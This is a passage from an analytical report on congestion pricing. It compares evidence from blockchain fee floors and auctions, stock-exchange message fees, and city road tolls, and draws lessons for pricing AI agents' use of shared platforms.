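In June 2025, Base cut its target from 70 million to 50 million units of gas. Over the next 30 days, spam was 34 per cent lower than in the 30 days before, and other use was 24 per cent lower. Spam fell more than other use, as the model predicts, but its share of all gas only went from 37 to 34 per cent. Much of the drop in gas use therefore came from genuine users.

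Even this small difference may have other causes. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, found that the number of bots scanning many pools on Base was already falling, from 309 in mid-June to 125 in early July, probably because a boom in AI-themed tokens was ending. On 7 July, still within the 30 days, Base also introduced Flashblocks, which divide each two-second block into 200-millisecond slices.

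Flashblocks made heavy transactions less likely to fit into the early slices, which drove out many of the bots that scan the most pools. Over four weeks, the number of scanning bots fell from 782 to 157, but their total spam rose 3 per cent because each remaining bot sent over four times as much per week. An agent platform that judged such a measure only by the number of accounts removed would wrongly conclude that it had worked very well.

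### Raising the price floor on Base

Base introduced a minimum base fee on 4 December 2025, according to its *Configuration Changelog*. By late February 2026, it had raised the minimum four times. Wang and colleagues compared the period after each change with an equally long period before it.

| New floor (wei per unit of gas) | Date | Change in spam | Change in other use | Spam's share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
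| 200,000 | 4 December | −40% | +9% | 27% → 17% |
| 500,000 | 18 December | −55% | +19% | 23% → 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 22 January | +104% | −6% | 6% → 12% |
| 2,000,000 | 2 February | +48% | −6% | 10% → 15% |
| 5,000,000 | 19 February | −20% | −3% | 12% → 10% |

Between October 2025 and February 2026, average daily spam fell by 28 per cent. Spam's share of gas was mostly below 10 per cent from March to June 2026, when the measurements end.

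These prices are tiny for an ordinary user. The Cryptonomist's *Base mainnet fee adjustment and gasLimit update scheduled for December 18* (2025) gives about $0.00015 as the cost of a typical transaction at the second floor. But a bot also pays for all its failures. With ether at $3,000, the 132 million units of gas behind one success in Flashbots' example would cost about $2 at the highest floor, so the bot would need to earn that much on each success to break even. At the first floor, it would have needed 8 cents. A direct trade that uses 200,000 units costs 0.3 cents even at the highest floor.

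In the two middle steps of the table, spam rose when the fee floor rose. If the price was at the floor throughout, spam that doubles when the floor doubles implies that the available profits roughly quadrupled. Wu and Öz do find a burst of new opportunities in late January. They describe a clearer case from September 2025, when two new tokens drew many short-lived bots to Base. Of the 504 scanning bots active in those four weeks, 464 appeared at no other time, and those 464 sent about 106 million failed transactions. A fixed floor can't rise in response to such a surge, so the only protection it offers is the level the operator had already set.

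The steps with the expected sign also have other possible explanations. Base changed its block settings in the same hour as the second increase, and trading was slow in late December. Base also changed how quickly its load-sensitive fee adjusts on 4 February, two days after the fourth increase.

The level of the floor is another reason for caution about crediting it with the fall in spam. Solmaz and colleagues found that the median price paid by arbitrage bots on Base in early 2025 was 4.7 million wei per unit of gas, almost exactly the floor of February 2026. At that price, the bots were using half of the network. A year later, spam of all kinds used about a tenth of it. The studies define spam differently, but not differently enough to explain the drop. Flashblocks, poorer trading opportunities or some other change must have contributed.

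Wu and Öz's data show more directly which bots the floor removed. Scanning bots made up 22 per cent of active arbitrage bots before the increases and 8 per cent after. Those that left tended to make many attempts and small trades. Bots that made just as many attempts but found large trades often stayed, and the remaining ones scanned as widely as before. A floor removes the attempts that are worth least to the sender, which are not necessarily the ones that burden the system most.

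Base changed its system again in November 2026. According to Base, it now produces a full block every 200 milliseconds and no longer uses Flashblocks. It also made each fee adjustment a tenth as large, so that the fee changes about as much per second as before.

### Floors and tips on other networks

Arbitrum has had a price floor of 0.01 gwei since March 2024. Solmaz and colleagues think this floor, shorter block times and a rule that handled transactions in order of arrival help explain why probing was so much rarer there than on Base and Optimism in early 2025.

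In January 2026, Arbitrum doubled the fee floor. According to the model, this should have cut spam by at least half. Over the next 90 days, spam fell by 23 per cent and other use by 16 per cent, so spam's share of use fell only slightly, from 21.5 to 20 per cent. Three new programs, at least two with the same owner, produced 45 per cent of the spam in February. On most days between September 2025 and April 2026, spam made up a larger share of use on Arbitrum than on Base, although Arbitrum's floor was higher throughout. Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons because the two networks differ in many other ways.

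The software that many of these networks share has an optional minimum base fee. Optimism's documentation recommends setting it to 100,000 wei, a fiftieth of Base's latest minimum. Its stated purpose is to spare users long bidding wars while the base fee climbs back from almost nothing, not to deter spam. Ethereum's blob fee recovered just as slowly before it had a reserve price.

Priority fees alone have not stopped blind probing. Solana, a fast blockchain independent of Ethereum, lets users pay a priority fee for better treatment, yet Flashbots reports that MEV bots took up 40 per cent of its space. In 2023, Umbra Research observed that bots on Solana sent redundant transactions instead of competing through higher priority fees. When the base price is low, making ten more attempts can be a cheaper way to get the right position than paying one large priority fee.

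Sorting transactions by tip does affect where spam lands in a block. Base puts higher tips first, and between January 2024 and June 2025 the first half of the block contained 42 per cent of the spam, with the rest in the cheaper second half. In Wang and colleagues' model, higher prices for early places reduce total spam only if enough users compete for those places, and low prices at the end of the block can even increase it.

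### Address poisoning after Ethereum's fees fell

After Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in December 2025, gas costs fell about six-fold by one researcher's measure, though the developers had expected no significant effect on fees for ordinary transactions. The drop was an unplanned test of how fees affect spam.

This spam is a form of fraud called address poisoning. The attacker creates an address that looks like one the victim often pays, and sends the victim a tiny sum from it. If the victim later copies the attacker's address from their payment history without checking every character, the payment goes to the attacker. Hardly anyone falls for it, so attackers depend on targeting many people.

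The researcher, Andrey Sergeenkov, tracked such transfers in 101 tokens. According to The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, he counted about 30,000 a day before the upgrade and 167,000 a day after it, with a peak of about 510,000 in January. Bashir (2026), in *Address Poisoning Attacks Surge on Ethereum Following Fee Reduction*, reports a similar jump for the dollar-linked token USDT, whose transfers of less than a cent rose from 4.2 million to 29.9 million.

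A 5.6-fold rise in volume after a six-fold fall in cost implies a price elasticity of about 1, close to what the model of trading bots predicts at low prices. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and attackers copying each other's success may also have contributed to the rise. The size of the price cut also depends on the measure. The Defiant reports that the average fee per transaction fell from about $0.50 to $0.20, which would make the elasticity nearly 2.

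Total activity on Ethereum also rose by half, to over two million transactions a day, according to Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge*. The extra poisoning transfers Sergeenkov reported would account for about a fifth of that increase, or more if attackers also used tokens he did not track.

The thieves took far more than they paid in fees. Protos' *Ethereum address poisoning spike, ‘wallets aren’t ready’ says researcher* gives confirmed losses of $4.9 million in the 73 days before the upgrade and $63.3 million in the 73 days after it. That averages about $2 per fraudulent transfer before and $5 after, although a single huge loss can dominate such an average. To make the average attempt unprofitable, the fee would have to be several dollars, many times what honest users were paying. The load-sensitive part of the fee fell just as the fraud became more common, because capacity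 had grown. Clearer warnings in wallet software would address this fraud more directly than any fee that Ethereum's users would accept.

### Selling the opportunity through an auction

Flashbots proposes removing the reason for probing instead of raising its price. Bots would see pending transactions inside secure hardware that prevents them from leaking the data or trading ahead of the user. A bot that spotted a coming price gap would then bid for the place directly behind the swap that creates it. Only the winning bidder would put a transaction on the blockchain, and the trade would need about 200,000 units of gas instead of 130 million.

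Flashbots builds such systems, so it has an interest in their adoption. It says that bots have used a similar one on Ethereum for several months, but concedes that an auction takes time, which limits how short blocks can be. Solmaz and colleagues are more doubtful, because bots that now send speculative transactions might flood the auction with speculative bids, and fast networks leave little time to sort them.

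Arbitrum has tried a partial version called Timeboost since April 2025, in which bidders compete every minute for an express lane. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, compared Arbitrum with four other networks over the two months before and after the launch. They counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other, a sign that traders are racing. Relative to the other networks, these repeats fell by 0.7 standard deviations, and revenue from failed repeats and the auction together rose by about as much. In a separate estimate from Arbitrum's own data, adjusted for trading volume and fees, repeats fell by 36 to 44 per cent.

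Spam on Base, one of the four comparison networks, was rising to its peak during those months, so that rise could account for part of the measured gap. The estimate from Arbitrum alone avoids this problem, but it cannot separate the auction's effect from the effects of other changes that spring.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) covers a year of the system's operation, to April 2026, and is much less favourable. Three companies won 99.74 per cent of the auctions. About 30 per cent of the 48.5 million express-lane transactions failed. Among all transactions on Arbitrum, the failure rate fell only from 13.8 to 12.6 per cent. From February 2026, Kairos, a firm that resells access to the lane, won most of the rounds, and the average price per round fell from between $10 and $30 to under $6.

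The two findings can both be true because Capponi and Zhu measured exact duplicates in the first two months, while Messias and Ferreira Torres measured failures of every kind over a longer period. An auction for speed gives traders less reason to send duplicate orders, but the winner still cannot see pending trades, so a bot searching for a price gap has to keep probing. Wu and Öz similarly argue that protection against failed transactions helps bots that already know which trade they want, but that blind probing will continue until there is a cheaper way to get the information.

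Many AI agents probe for the same reason, to get information. If an agent checks every few seconds whether a restaurant has a free table, a higher price per request will only make it check less often. If the restaurant's system sent out a notice when a table came free, the agent would have no reason to check. But a thousand agents might receive the notice at once and all try to book, so the restaurant would also need a way to choose among them that doesn't reward the fastest or most persistent, such as an auction or a lottery.

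## Message fees on automated stock traders

Stock markets had to deal with large volumes of automated requests before blockchains did. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange was charging for excessive orders by 2005, and regulators or exchanges in Canada, Italy and Norway introduced similar fees in 2012. None of these fees rose when the exchange was busy, so they are evidence of how automated traders respond to a charge, but not of how they respond to one that rises with load, like Ethereum's.

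On most exchanges, traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and each offer waits in a public order book until someone accepts it or the sender cancels it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, and the quantity on offer is the depth. Market makers are firms that post offers on both sides and earn the spread. Whenever the price moves, they have to update their offers quickly, or a faster trader will accept an outdated one.

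The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders a trader sends, often including changes and cancellations, divided by the number of trades that result. A high ratio can be a sign of manipulation, such as flooding an exchange to slow rivals, but honest market makers have high ratios too. A message fee either charges for every message or penalises traders whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

### Canada's charge on every message

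Canada's investment industry regulator used to recover the cost of monitoring the market through fees on trades. *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that the regulator began charging for messages as well in April 2012, so that its fees would reflect what was driving its costs. That month, a message cost about 0.022 cents and a trade about 5.5 cents. The regulator billed brokers and exchanges, and brokers passed the fees on to their most active clients.

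*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compared March with April for the shares of 248 companies. Of about 3,500 trading accounts, 94 sent four fifths of all messages, and those 94 cut their traffic by about 30 per cent. Yet they averaged 250,000 messages a day each, which would have cost an account only $55 a day at the April price.

Malinova and colleagues think traders reacted so strongly because they could not predict the bill. The regulator divided its computing costs among traders according to their share of all messages, and worked out the price per message only after the month had ended. This price falls when traffic rises, the opposite of a load-sensitive fee. The researchers estimate that the regulator had to recover about $850,000 a month. That is 0.026 cents per message for 3.3 billion messages, and 0.037 cents if there are 30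 per cent fewer.

Spreads widened by 9 per cent. Market makers were updating their offers less often, which left them more exposed to faster traders, and they appear to have widened the spread to cover the risk. Large investors paid the wider spreads but earned more on orders that traded immediately, so their overall returns did not change significantly. Small investors did worse, mainly on offers left waiting in the order book. Their average loss for the day rose from 39 cents to 64 cents per $1,000 traded. The 2013 paper found no significant change in the spreads small investors paid, but *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) reports that a later version found their trading costs had risen.

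The Canadian study had no comparison group. The value of shares traded also fell by almost a quarter between the two months, so a slower market may explain some of the drop in messages. Malinova and colleagues point out that message traffic in the United States did not fall noticeably at the time. A separate study covering 19 months on a smaller Canadian exchange also found wider spreads.

### Italy's penalty and tax

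The Milan stock exchange introduced its penalty in April 2012, at the request of the national regulator. It calculated each member firm's ratio of orders to trades every day and charged one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade. The rate rose to 2.5 cents for the highest ratios, but no firm paid more than €1,000 a day. A firm that made 1,000 trades in a day could therefore send 100,000 orders free, reach the maximum charge with its next 100,000, and pay nothing for any more that day.

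The effect was large relative to the money involved. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite the regulator's finding that the average daily order-to-trade ratio fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less. Three firms would have paid most of the penalties if they had carried on as before, but the exchange collected almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms feared tougher rules if they did not comply.

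The researchers compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from other eurozone countries, over the two months before and after the change. Spreads did not change relative to the comparison group, but depth fell by about 20 per cent at the best prices and by about 30 per cent across the five best price levels. Prices moved about 45 per cent further over a run of ten trades, which raised costs for anyone buying or selling in bulk. Depth also fell when they counted all electronic exchanges together, so the missing orders had not just moved to Milan's competitors.

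*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) followed 100 Italian and 120 German stocks for three years and found no meaningful effect on liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. The two studies of Italy conflict less than they seem to. Both found no change in spreads, and Capelle-Blancard did not measure the depth of the order book, where Friederich and Payne found the most damage. His measure of how far trading moves prices uses daily totals, so it could miss a change that lasts ten trades.

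In 2013, Italy introduced a tax of 0.02 per cent on the value of computer-generated orders. It applied when a trader changed or cancelled more than about 60 per cent of its orders in a security in one day, but market making was exempt. On a €10,000 order, the tax was €2, or 200 times the exchange's basic penalty. The government introduced it together with a general tax on share purchases, and Capelle-Blancard did not estimate their effects separately. Together, the two taxes had no clear effect on spreads, but they changed where people traded, because the general tax was 0.22 per cent for private deals and 0.12 per cent on exchanges. Over the following year, private deals in Italian shares fell by 80 per cent, while trading on the Milan exchange rose by 8 per cent.

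### Oslo's exemptions for useful orders

From September 2012, the Oslo exchange charged 0.05 kroner for each message above 70 per trade, calculated monthly. It did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that offered a better price or a larger quantity. These exemptions spared market makers much of the fee. When the price of a share rises, for example, a market maker raises both its buying and selling prices. The higher buying price is a better offer, so only the change to the selling price can count.

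Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks with high and low order-to-trade ratios and found no significant change in spreads, depth or volatility. They also found no sign that trading had moved to other exchanges. The fee imposed little cost on anyone, because no trader had ever paid it by 2017.

It is less clear that the fee reduced traffic. The researchers found 64 cases in which a trader's ratio in a particular stock was above 50 in May. By September, the ratio in those cases had fallen by 36 per cent on average, while in all other cases it had risen by 54 per cent. Jørgensen and colleagues think traders were responding to the fee. But unusually high ratios tend to fall and low ones to rise even when nothing changes, so some of this would have happened without the fee. When the researchers compared whole stocks, the ratio fell by about 11 more in stocks with high ratios than in the others,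 but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Two Indian fees with opposite results

In *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2023) studied two fees on India's National Stock Exchange. The exchange introduced the first in the early days of algorithmic trading because orders were overloading its computers. It covered all orders for futures and options, which are contracts whose value depends on a share price. The regulator introduced the second later because of public concern about algorithms. This fee exempted market makers and applied only to algorithmic orders more than 1 per cent away from the last traded price.

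The exchange's original fee lowered the order-to-trade ratio and made the market more liquid. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that it removed unproductive orders that had clogged the queue, which left market makers less exposed to faster traders. Some message-heavy trading moved to the ordinary share market, where the fee did not apply. The regulator's fee had no effect on the overall ratio or on liquidity, but traders placed a smaller share of their orders outside the 1 per cent band, which suggests that they moved those orders just inside it.

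India's exemptions changed in April 2026. The penalty now does not apply to algorithmic orders within 0.75 per cent of the last price, down from 1 per cent, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi revises order to trade ratio framework for algo trading*. For options on shares, however, SEBI, the market regulator, has greatly widened the exemption, which now covers orders within 40 per cent or 20 rupees of the last price, whichever is more. If an option last traded at 30 rupees, a trader can send any number of orders priced between 10 and 50 rupees without a penalty.

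### Why the results differ

| Fee | Orders or traders it spared | Message traffic | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | some registered market makers | down about 30% | spreads up 9% |
| Italy, exchange penalty | none | ratio down sharply | less depth in one study, no lasting effect in another |
| Oslo | orders that lasted or improved the market | high ratios fell, cause uncertain | no significant change |
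| India, exchange's fee | none | ratio down | improved |
| India, regulator's fee | orders near the last price, market makers | ratio unchanged | no change |

Much of the difference comes from how the fees treated market makers. Canada exempted some registered market makers, but not the high-speed firms that did the same job informally. Direct Edge, an American exchange, dropped its penalty after three months in 2012. Friederich and Payne report that it had concluded the penalty discouraged useful orders, especially in shares that seldom trade. An agent platform could make the same mistake by penalising agents that make many calls per completed task, since careful checking also takes many calls.

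But the exchange's fee in India applied to every trader and still improved the market, probably because the exchange was overloaded and removing some messages helped everyone else. If a system has plenty of spare capacity, a message fee discourages useful activity without relieving congestion. This favours a fee that rises with load over a flat charge on every action, such as the micro-taxes that Tomašev and colleagues suggest for agents.

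A threshold also gives traders no reason to save messages while they are below it. Under the Italian rule, each firm's allowance of free orders depended on its trades, so a firm could not gain free orders by splitting up, but it could by combining different activities. A firm with 30,000 orders and 100 trades has an order-to-trade ratio of 300 and pays a penalty. If it merges with a firm that has 10,000 orders and 1,000 trades, the joint ratio is about 36 and the penalty disappears, though the exchange still receives 40,000 orders. Traders can also lower their ratio by making tiny trades, so Oslo ignored any executed order worth less than 500 kroner. An agent platform that measured calls per completed task would need a similar minimum, or agents could complete trivial tasks to earn free calls.

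### Fees and halts in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points, or roughly 9 per cent, and recovered within minutes, as Pension Pulse's *The Wall Street Code?* (2013) recounts. In a joint report later that year, the American market regulators described how automated traders had worsened the fall. An algorithm selling $4.1 billion of futures on a share index aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of these contracts and resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

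A penalty on high order-to-trade ratios would have done little to stop this, because heavy trading lowers the ratio. A charge on each trade would have had to be much larger than Canada's. Each contract was worth about $55,000, so a 1 per cent fall in the price cost its owner $550. A fee of 5.5 cents rising by 12.5 per cent every second would have reached only 29 cents after 14 seconds. A fee of several dollars might have stopped high-speed traders from passing contracts around for tiny profits. But the selling algorithm sold regardless of price, so a fee presumably wouldn't have stopped it. The fee would also have discouraged the buyers the market needed.

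The Chicago exchange's computers then halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. One episode is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery. A halt works even if no algorithm checks the price, and it gives traders time to notice that something is wrong. The pause covered only the futures, though, and many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. To stop a cascade of agents, a halt would have to cover every platform the cascade spreads through.

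The studies of message fees did not test whether the fees prevent crashes, but some measured volatility. Oslo's fee had no significant effect on it. In Italy, Capelle-Blancard found that volatility rose after the exchange's penalty and fell after the taxes, though the eurozone debt crisis may have affected Italian and German shares differently. If Friederich and Payne are right about depth, Italy's penalty made the market more fragile, because a large sale pushes the price further when fewer buyers are waiting. A single message can also start a crash. Aggarwal and colleagues mention a crash on India's National Stock Exchange in October 2012 that began with a mistyped order.

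## Road tolls and the ways congestion charges fail

The stock market fees fell mainly on a few professional firms. Road tolls show how millions of ordinary people respond to a congestion charge, and London's has been in place for more than twenty years. Most city tolls depend on the time of day, not on how heavy the traffic is that day. Tolls in some American motorway lanes rise and fall with measured traffic, which makes them the closest road equivalent of Ethereum's fee.

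### Stockholm, London and New York

Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2), depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a ring around the inner city. Traffic across the ring fell by about 20 per cent, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014). Residents narrowly voted to keep the charge, and it returned in August 2007. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, found that the reduction grew slightly over the first five years, after adjusting for outside influences on traffic.

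London's charge began in February 2003 as a flat £5 for driving in the centre on a weekday. Delays fell by about 30 per cent at first, but by 2007 they were as bad as before. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, reported that the number of vehicles entering the zone, not counting two-wheelers, was still about a fifth lower than before the charge. It blamed the slower traffic largely on roadworks, many of them to replace old water mains, and it had also given road space to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Wang and Xu, in *The Effect of a Congestion Charge on Traffic*, found that the charge's effect also faded, and concluded that the charge has to go up from time to time. If Transport for London is right, the charge kept limiting traffic while the streets lost capacity. An agent platform that lost a third of its servers would have the same problem if its fee still aimed at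 the old target load.

New York has charged most cars $9 a day since January 2025 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, and a quarter of that overnight. The *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report*, by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and the city's subway and buses, estimates that entries from January to October 2025 were 11 per cent below a baseline that assumes traffic would otherwise have stayed at its 2022 and 2023 level. Driving within the zone fell by 7.1 per cent from the year before. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), a small data site's analysis of the MTA's camera counts, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were a further 3.4 per cent below those of a year earlier.

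The gain in traffic speed is less clear. The MTA reports that speeds rose 4.6 per cent. However, *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), a set of slides from the Transportation Research Board, gives an average of 8.45 miles per hour in 2024 and 8.50 in 2025 for taxi and app-based car trips entirely inside the area. The city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has since dropped to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest on record, according to SparkyData.

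These figures compare New York with its own past, so they include the effects of everything else that changed. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other large American cities. It estimates that speeds in the zone are 11 per cent higher than they would have been without the toll. If that estimate and the MTA's measured the same thing, traffic would have slowed by about 6 per cent without the toll. The paper's method is better for judging the toll, but drivers comparing their trips with those in 2024 may not notice much difference.

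### Diversion to free roads and cheaper hours

*For Whom the Bridge Tolls* points out that a toll around a city centre may simply move congestion to nearby roads that remain free. The three cities show little sign of this. In Stockholm, only one road between the north and south of the city was free during the trial, and *The Stockholm congestion charging system* (Eliasson and Hugosson, 2006) reported that traffic on it had barely increased. In New York, traffic fell by 5 per cent on the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway and by 7.4 per cent on the Cross Bronx Expressway, according to an MTA press release, *ICYMI* (2026).

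When people stop driving downtown, they also disappear from the roads that lead there. In *The City-Wide Effects of Tolling Downtown Drivers* (2022, final version 2024), Herzog calculated what share of the traffic on each London road would have to pay the charge. Traffic fell most, relative to other roads, where that share was highest, even though those roads were free. Cook and colleagues found the same pattern in New York. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on roads where at least 80 per cent of drivers were going to or from the zone, and by 1 to 1.5 per cent on main roads where fewer than 20 per cent were.

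Some drivers changed the hour of their trip instead. New York's full weekday rate starts at 5 a.m., and entries have risen only in the hour before that. The MTA counts this as a success because the streets have room then. Taxis and trucks kept to their usual hours.

Software agents could switch to a free service far more easily than drivers can switch roads, provided it can replace the priced one. A fee on a database also reduces the load on a search service that agents use alongside it, but if a rival database is free, agents can move there at once. Many agents also lose nothing by waiting, so a price cut scheduled for 9 p.m. could bring thousands of them in the same second. Small, frequent price changes would avoid such a rush.

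The usual remedy for diversion is to charge over a wider area, and Stockholm began charging on its bypass in 2016. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) found that drivers' price elasticity was lower there than at the original ring.

### Freed road space fills up again

Faster traffic makes driving more attractive. In New York, the gain in speed was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, and Cook and colleagues think some drivers came back when they noticed how fast the roads had become. Some of the gain remains because those who return still have to pay.

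People who don't pay the charge have no such reason to drive less. Herzog found that as drivers bound for central London left the roads leading there, people travelling between other parts of the city switched from public transport to cars. In his simulations, the charge reduces traffic across the whole region by 1 per cent, and the reduction would be larger if nobody responded by switching to driving or by changing home or job.

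New York has a similar gap inside its zone. Taxis and app-based cars don't pay the $9 charge. Their passengers pay 75 cents or $1.50 per trip, on top of an older surcharge. These cars now account for nearly half of the miles driven in the zone. In 2026, weekday entries by private cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 per cent, while entries by taxis and app-based cars rose by 2 per cent.

The TRB slides include a proposal by the policy analyst Charles Komanoff to charge these cars for each minute they spend in the zone. App-based cars would pay 30 cents a minute instead of $4.25 a trip, with the older surcharge included in both figures. His traffic model predicts that the change would raise the toll's effect on speeds from 4.3 to 6.4 per cent and bring in the same revenue.

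Base's operator found that bots took much of the capacity it had added, so this kind of refilling doesn't depend on human habits. A fee that rises with load limits refilling better than a fixed toll does, but only among those who pay it, and only if it is based on what they use. A platform that charged agents per session instead of per call would repeat New York's mistake with taxis.

### Tolls that are too low or too slow

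The Cato Institute explains that to set an efficient charge, a city would need to know how much traffic a road can carry, what drivers' time is worth and how strongly they respond to price. In practice, politics often determines the charge. The MTA's board approved a toll of $15, but the state began with $9 and scheduled increases to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, regardless of traffic.

The price of the toll lanes on Interstate 405 near Seattle adjusts much faster. A formula recalculates it every five minutes, with the aim of keeping traffic in the lanes at 45 miles per hour or more for 90 per cent of the time. But the price can't go above $10. Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, estimated that raising the limit to $12 would make drivers and the public better off by another $1,700 a day in total, because the formula could raise the price further when traffic is heaviest.

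Frequent changes to the charge may achieve less in a city. When Stockholm and Gothenburg raised their charges, traffic responded less, relative to the size of the increase, than it had to the original charges, probably because the drivers who could most easily give up the trip had already done so. Börjesson and Kristoffersson conclude that varying the charge by day or season would have little effect. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that demand became more sensitive to price over time in Stockholm and less sensitive in Gothenburg.

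Even a toll that always matches the current harm can fail. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, studied a model in which some drivers are in more of a hurry than others. The harm done by an extra car then depends on which drivers it delays as well as on how many cars there are. Traffic can settle into a pattern worse than the best one, and the toll will keep it there because it matches the harm done in that pattern. Fujishima avoids this in a simple network by calculating the toll as if each road already had the right mix of drivers.

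All of these problems could occur on an agent platform, where slow adjustment would do more damage because cascades grow so fast.

### Who gives up driving

The studies of London and Seattle found that poorer people gain most from tolls on average, whereas critics expect tolls to clear the roads for the rich because a $9 toll matters more to a cleaner than to a banker. In Herzog's simulations, low-skill workers gain most from London's charge because more than half of their jobs are in the outer boroughs, where they drive on free roads that have become faster. Near Seattle, Cook and Li found that the poorest quarter of drivers gained about $5,000 of the $8,500 total daily benefit. These drivers tend to live further out, and on long trips the toll rises more slowly than the time saved.

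These are averages, and a low-paid worker who has to drive into central London still loses. The Seattle total also assumes that all toll revenue goes back to the public. Before the revenue is returned, drivers as a group are $29,100 a day worse off, and the lanes raise $37,600. Cook and Li also tested discounts for low-income drivers, which would help the people who received them but slow the toll lanes and reduce the total benefit.

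Congestion fees could also price out poorer users of agents, because their principals' budgets differ widely. The reassuring results for road tolls depend on where people live and work, so they don't carry over to agents. Equal rebates would help. If a platform collected $10,000 a day from 100 customers and paid $100 back to each, a customer who had paid $20 would gain $80, and everyone would still save the full fee by making one fewer call. But a rebate for every account would give people a reason to open more accounts, so the platform would have to verify who its customers are.

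### Revenue, exemptions and reversals

New York's toll raised $578 million in 2025, according to the TRB slides. State law requires the toll to support $15 billion of public transport projects, which the slides list as its first goal, ahead of reducing congestion. An operator that needs this revenue can't easily afford a toll that keeps too many drivers away. So far there is no sign that this has led the MTA to encourage traffic. Its need for money may even have helped to keep the toll in place, since cancelling it would leave a gap in the budget. This problem comes from the operator's finances rather than drivers' habits, so it could arise on any platform that keeps its fees, as the earlier example of a company inventing traffic shows. The I-405 lanes are explicitly meant to reduce congestion, not to raise revenue, so the public can judge the operator by that aim.

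A city can also spend much of the revenue on collecting it. London spent about half of its congestion charge revenue on running the scheme during the first ten years, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Lessons from London After 10 Years of the Congestion Charge* (2013). Metering AI agents with software should be much cheaper.

Exemptions weaken a charge less visibly than a low price does. According to SFCTA's *Downtown Congestion Pricing Study* (2020), London gave residents of the zone a 90 per cent discount in 2020 and charged nothing for vehicles with nine or more seats or for cars that met a clean-vehicle standard. Stockholm exempted cars that ran on alternative fuels until the end of 2008, and Börjesson and colleagues found that people bought more of them as a result. Those cars were better for the air but took up as much road as any others. The TRB slides also raise the concern that owners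 of licensed for-hire cars avoid New York's toll when making private trips. Software agents could exploit exemptions even more easily, since changing an account's label takes less effort than buying a different car. If a platform exempted research agents, many operators would soon label their agents as research agents.

Politicians can also withdraw a charge altogether. London extended its zone westward in 2007 and dropped the extension in 2010 because residents disliked it. New York's governor suspended the toll in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and brought it back that November at the lower price. The federal government then tried to revoke its approval, and a judge ruled the attempt unlawful. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the same administration offered other cities $100 million in grants for traffic measures that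 include congestion pricing. These reversals depend on voters, but a company might drop a fee just as quickly if its largest customers threatened to leave. A trial period can help. In Stockholm, opinion seemed to move in favour of the charge during the trial, as people saw the queues shrink.

### When a higher toll attracts drivers

Two motorways near Minneapolis have lanes that are free for car-pools and buses and open to solo drivers for a toll. Sensors count the cars in these lanes, and every three minutes a formula sets the toll between 25 cents and $8, raising it as the lanes fill. The state's transport department assumed that a higher toll would keep some drivers out.

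Janson and Levinson, in *HOT or Not*, tested whether higher tolls deter drivers. Ordinary toll records can't settle the question, because tolls rise at the same busy times when drivers most want to escape the free lanes. According to Mobility Lab, they ran three field experiments in which they changed how the toll depended on traffic without telling drivers. When the toll rose, more drivers paid it, with a price elasticity of demand that was positive but below 1.

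The likely reason is that drivers can see the toll on a sign but not the road several miles ahead. They take a high toll to mean that the free lanes are jammed and the toll lane will save them a lot of time. Over two years, however, they saved an average of only 0.8 to 2.9 minutes for an average toll of $1.37 to $2.91, depending on the road and time of day. That works out at $61 to $124 for each hour saved, while the state values drivers' time at $15.60 an hour. Janson and Levinson suggest that drivers overestimated the time they saved, but were also paying for a more reliable and less stressful trip. Some drivers used business accounts and didn't pay the toll themselves, much like an agent whose principal gets the bill.

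This behaviour makes the formula increase the traffic it is meant to limit. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the toll goes from $2.00 to $2.20. About 5 per cent more solo drivers then enter, the lanes get fuller, and the formula raises the toll again. At some price drivers must start to stay away, but until then each increase adds to the load.

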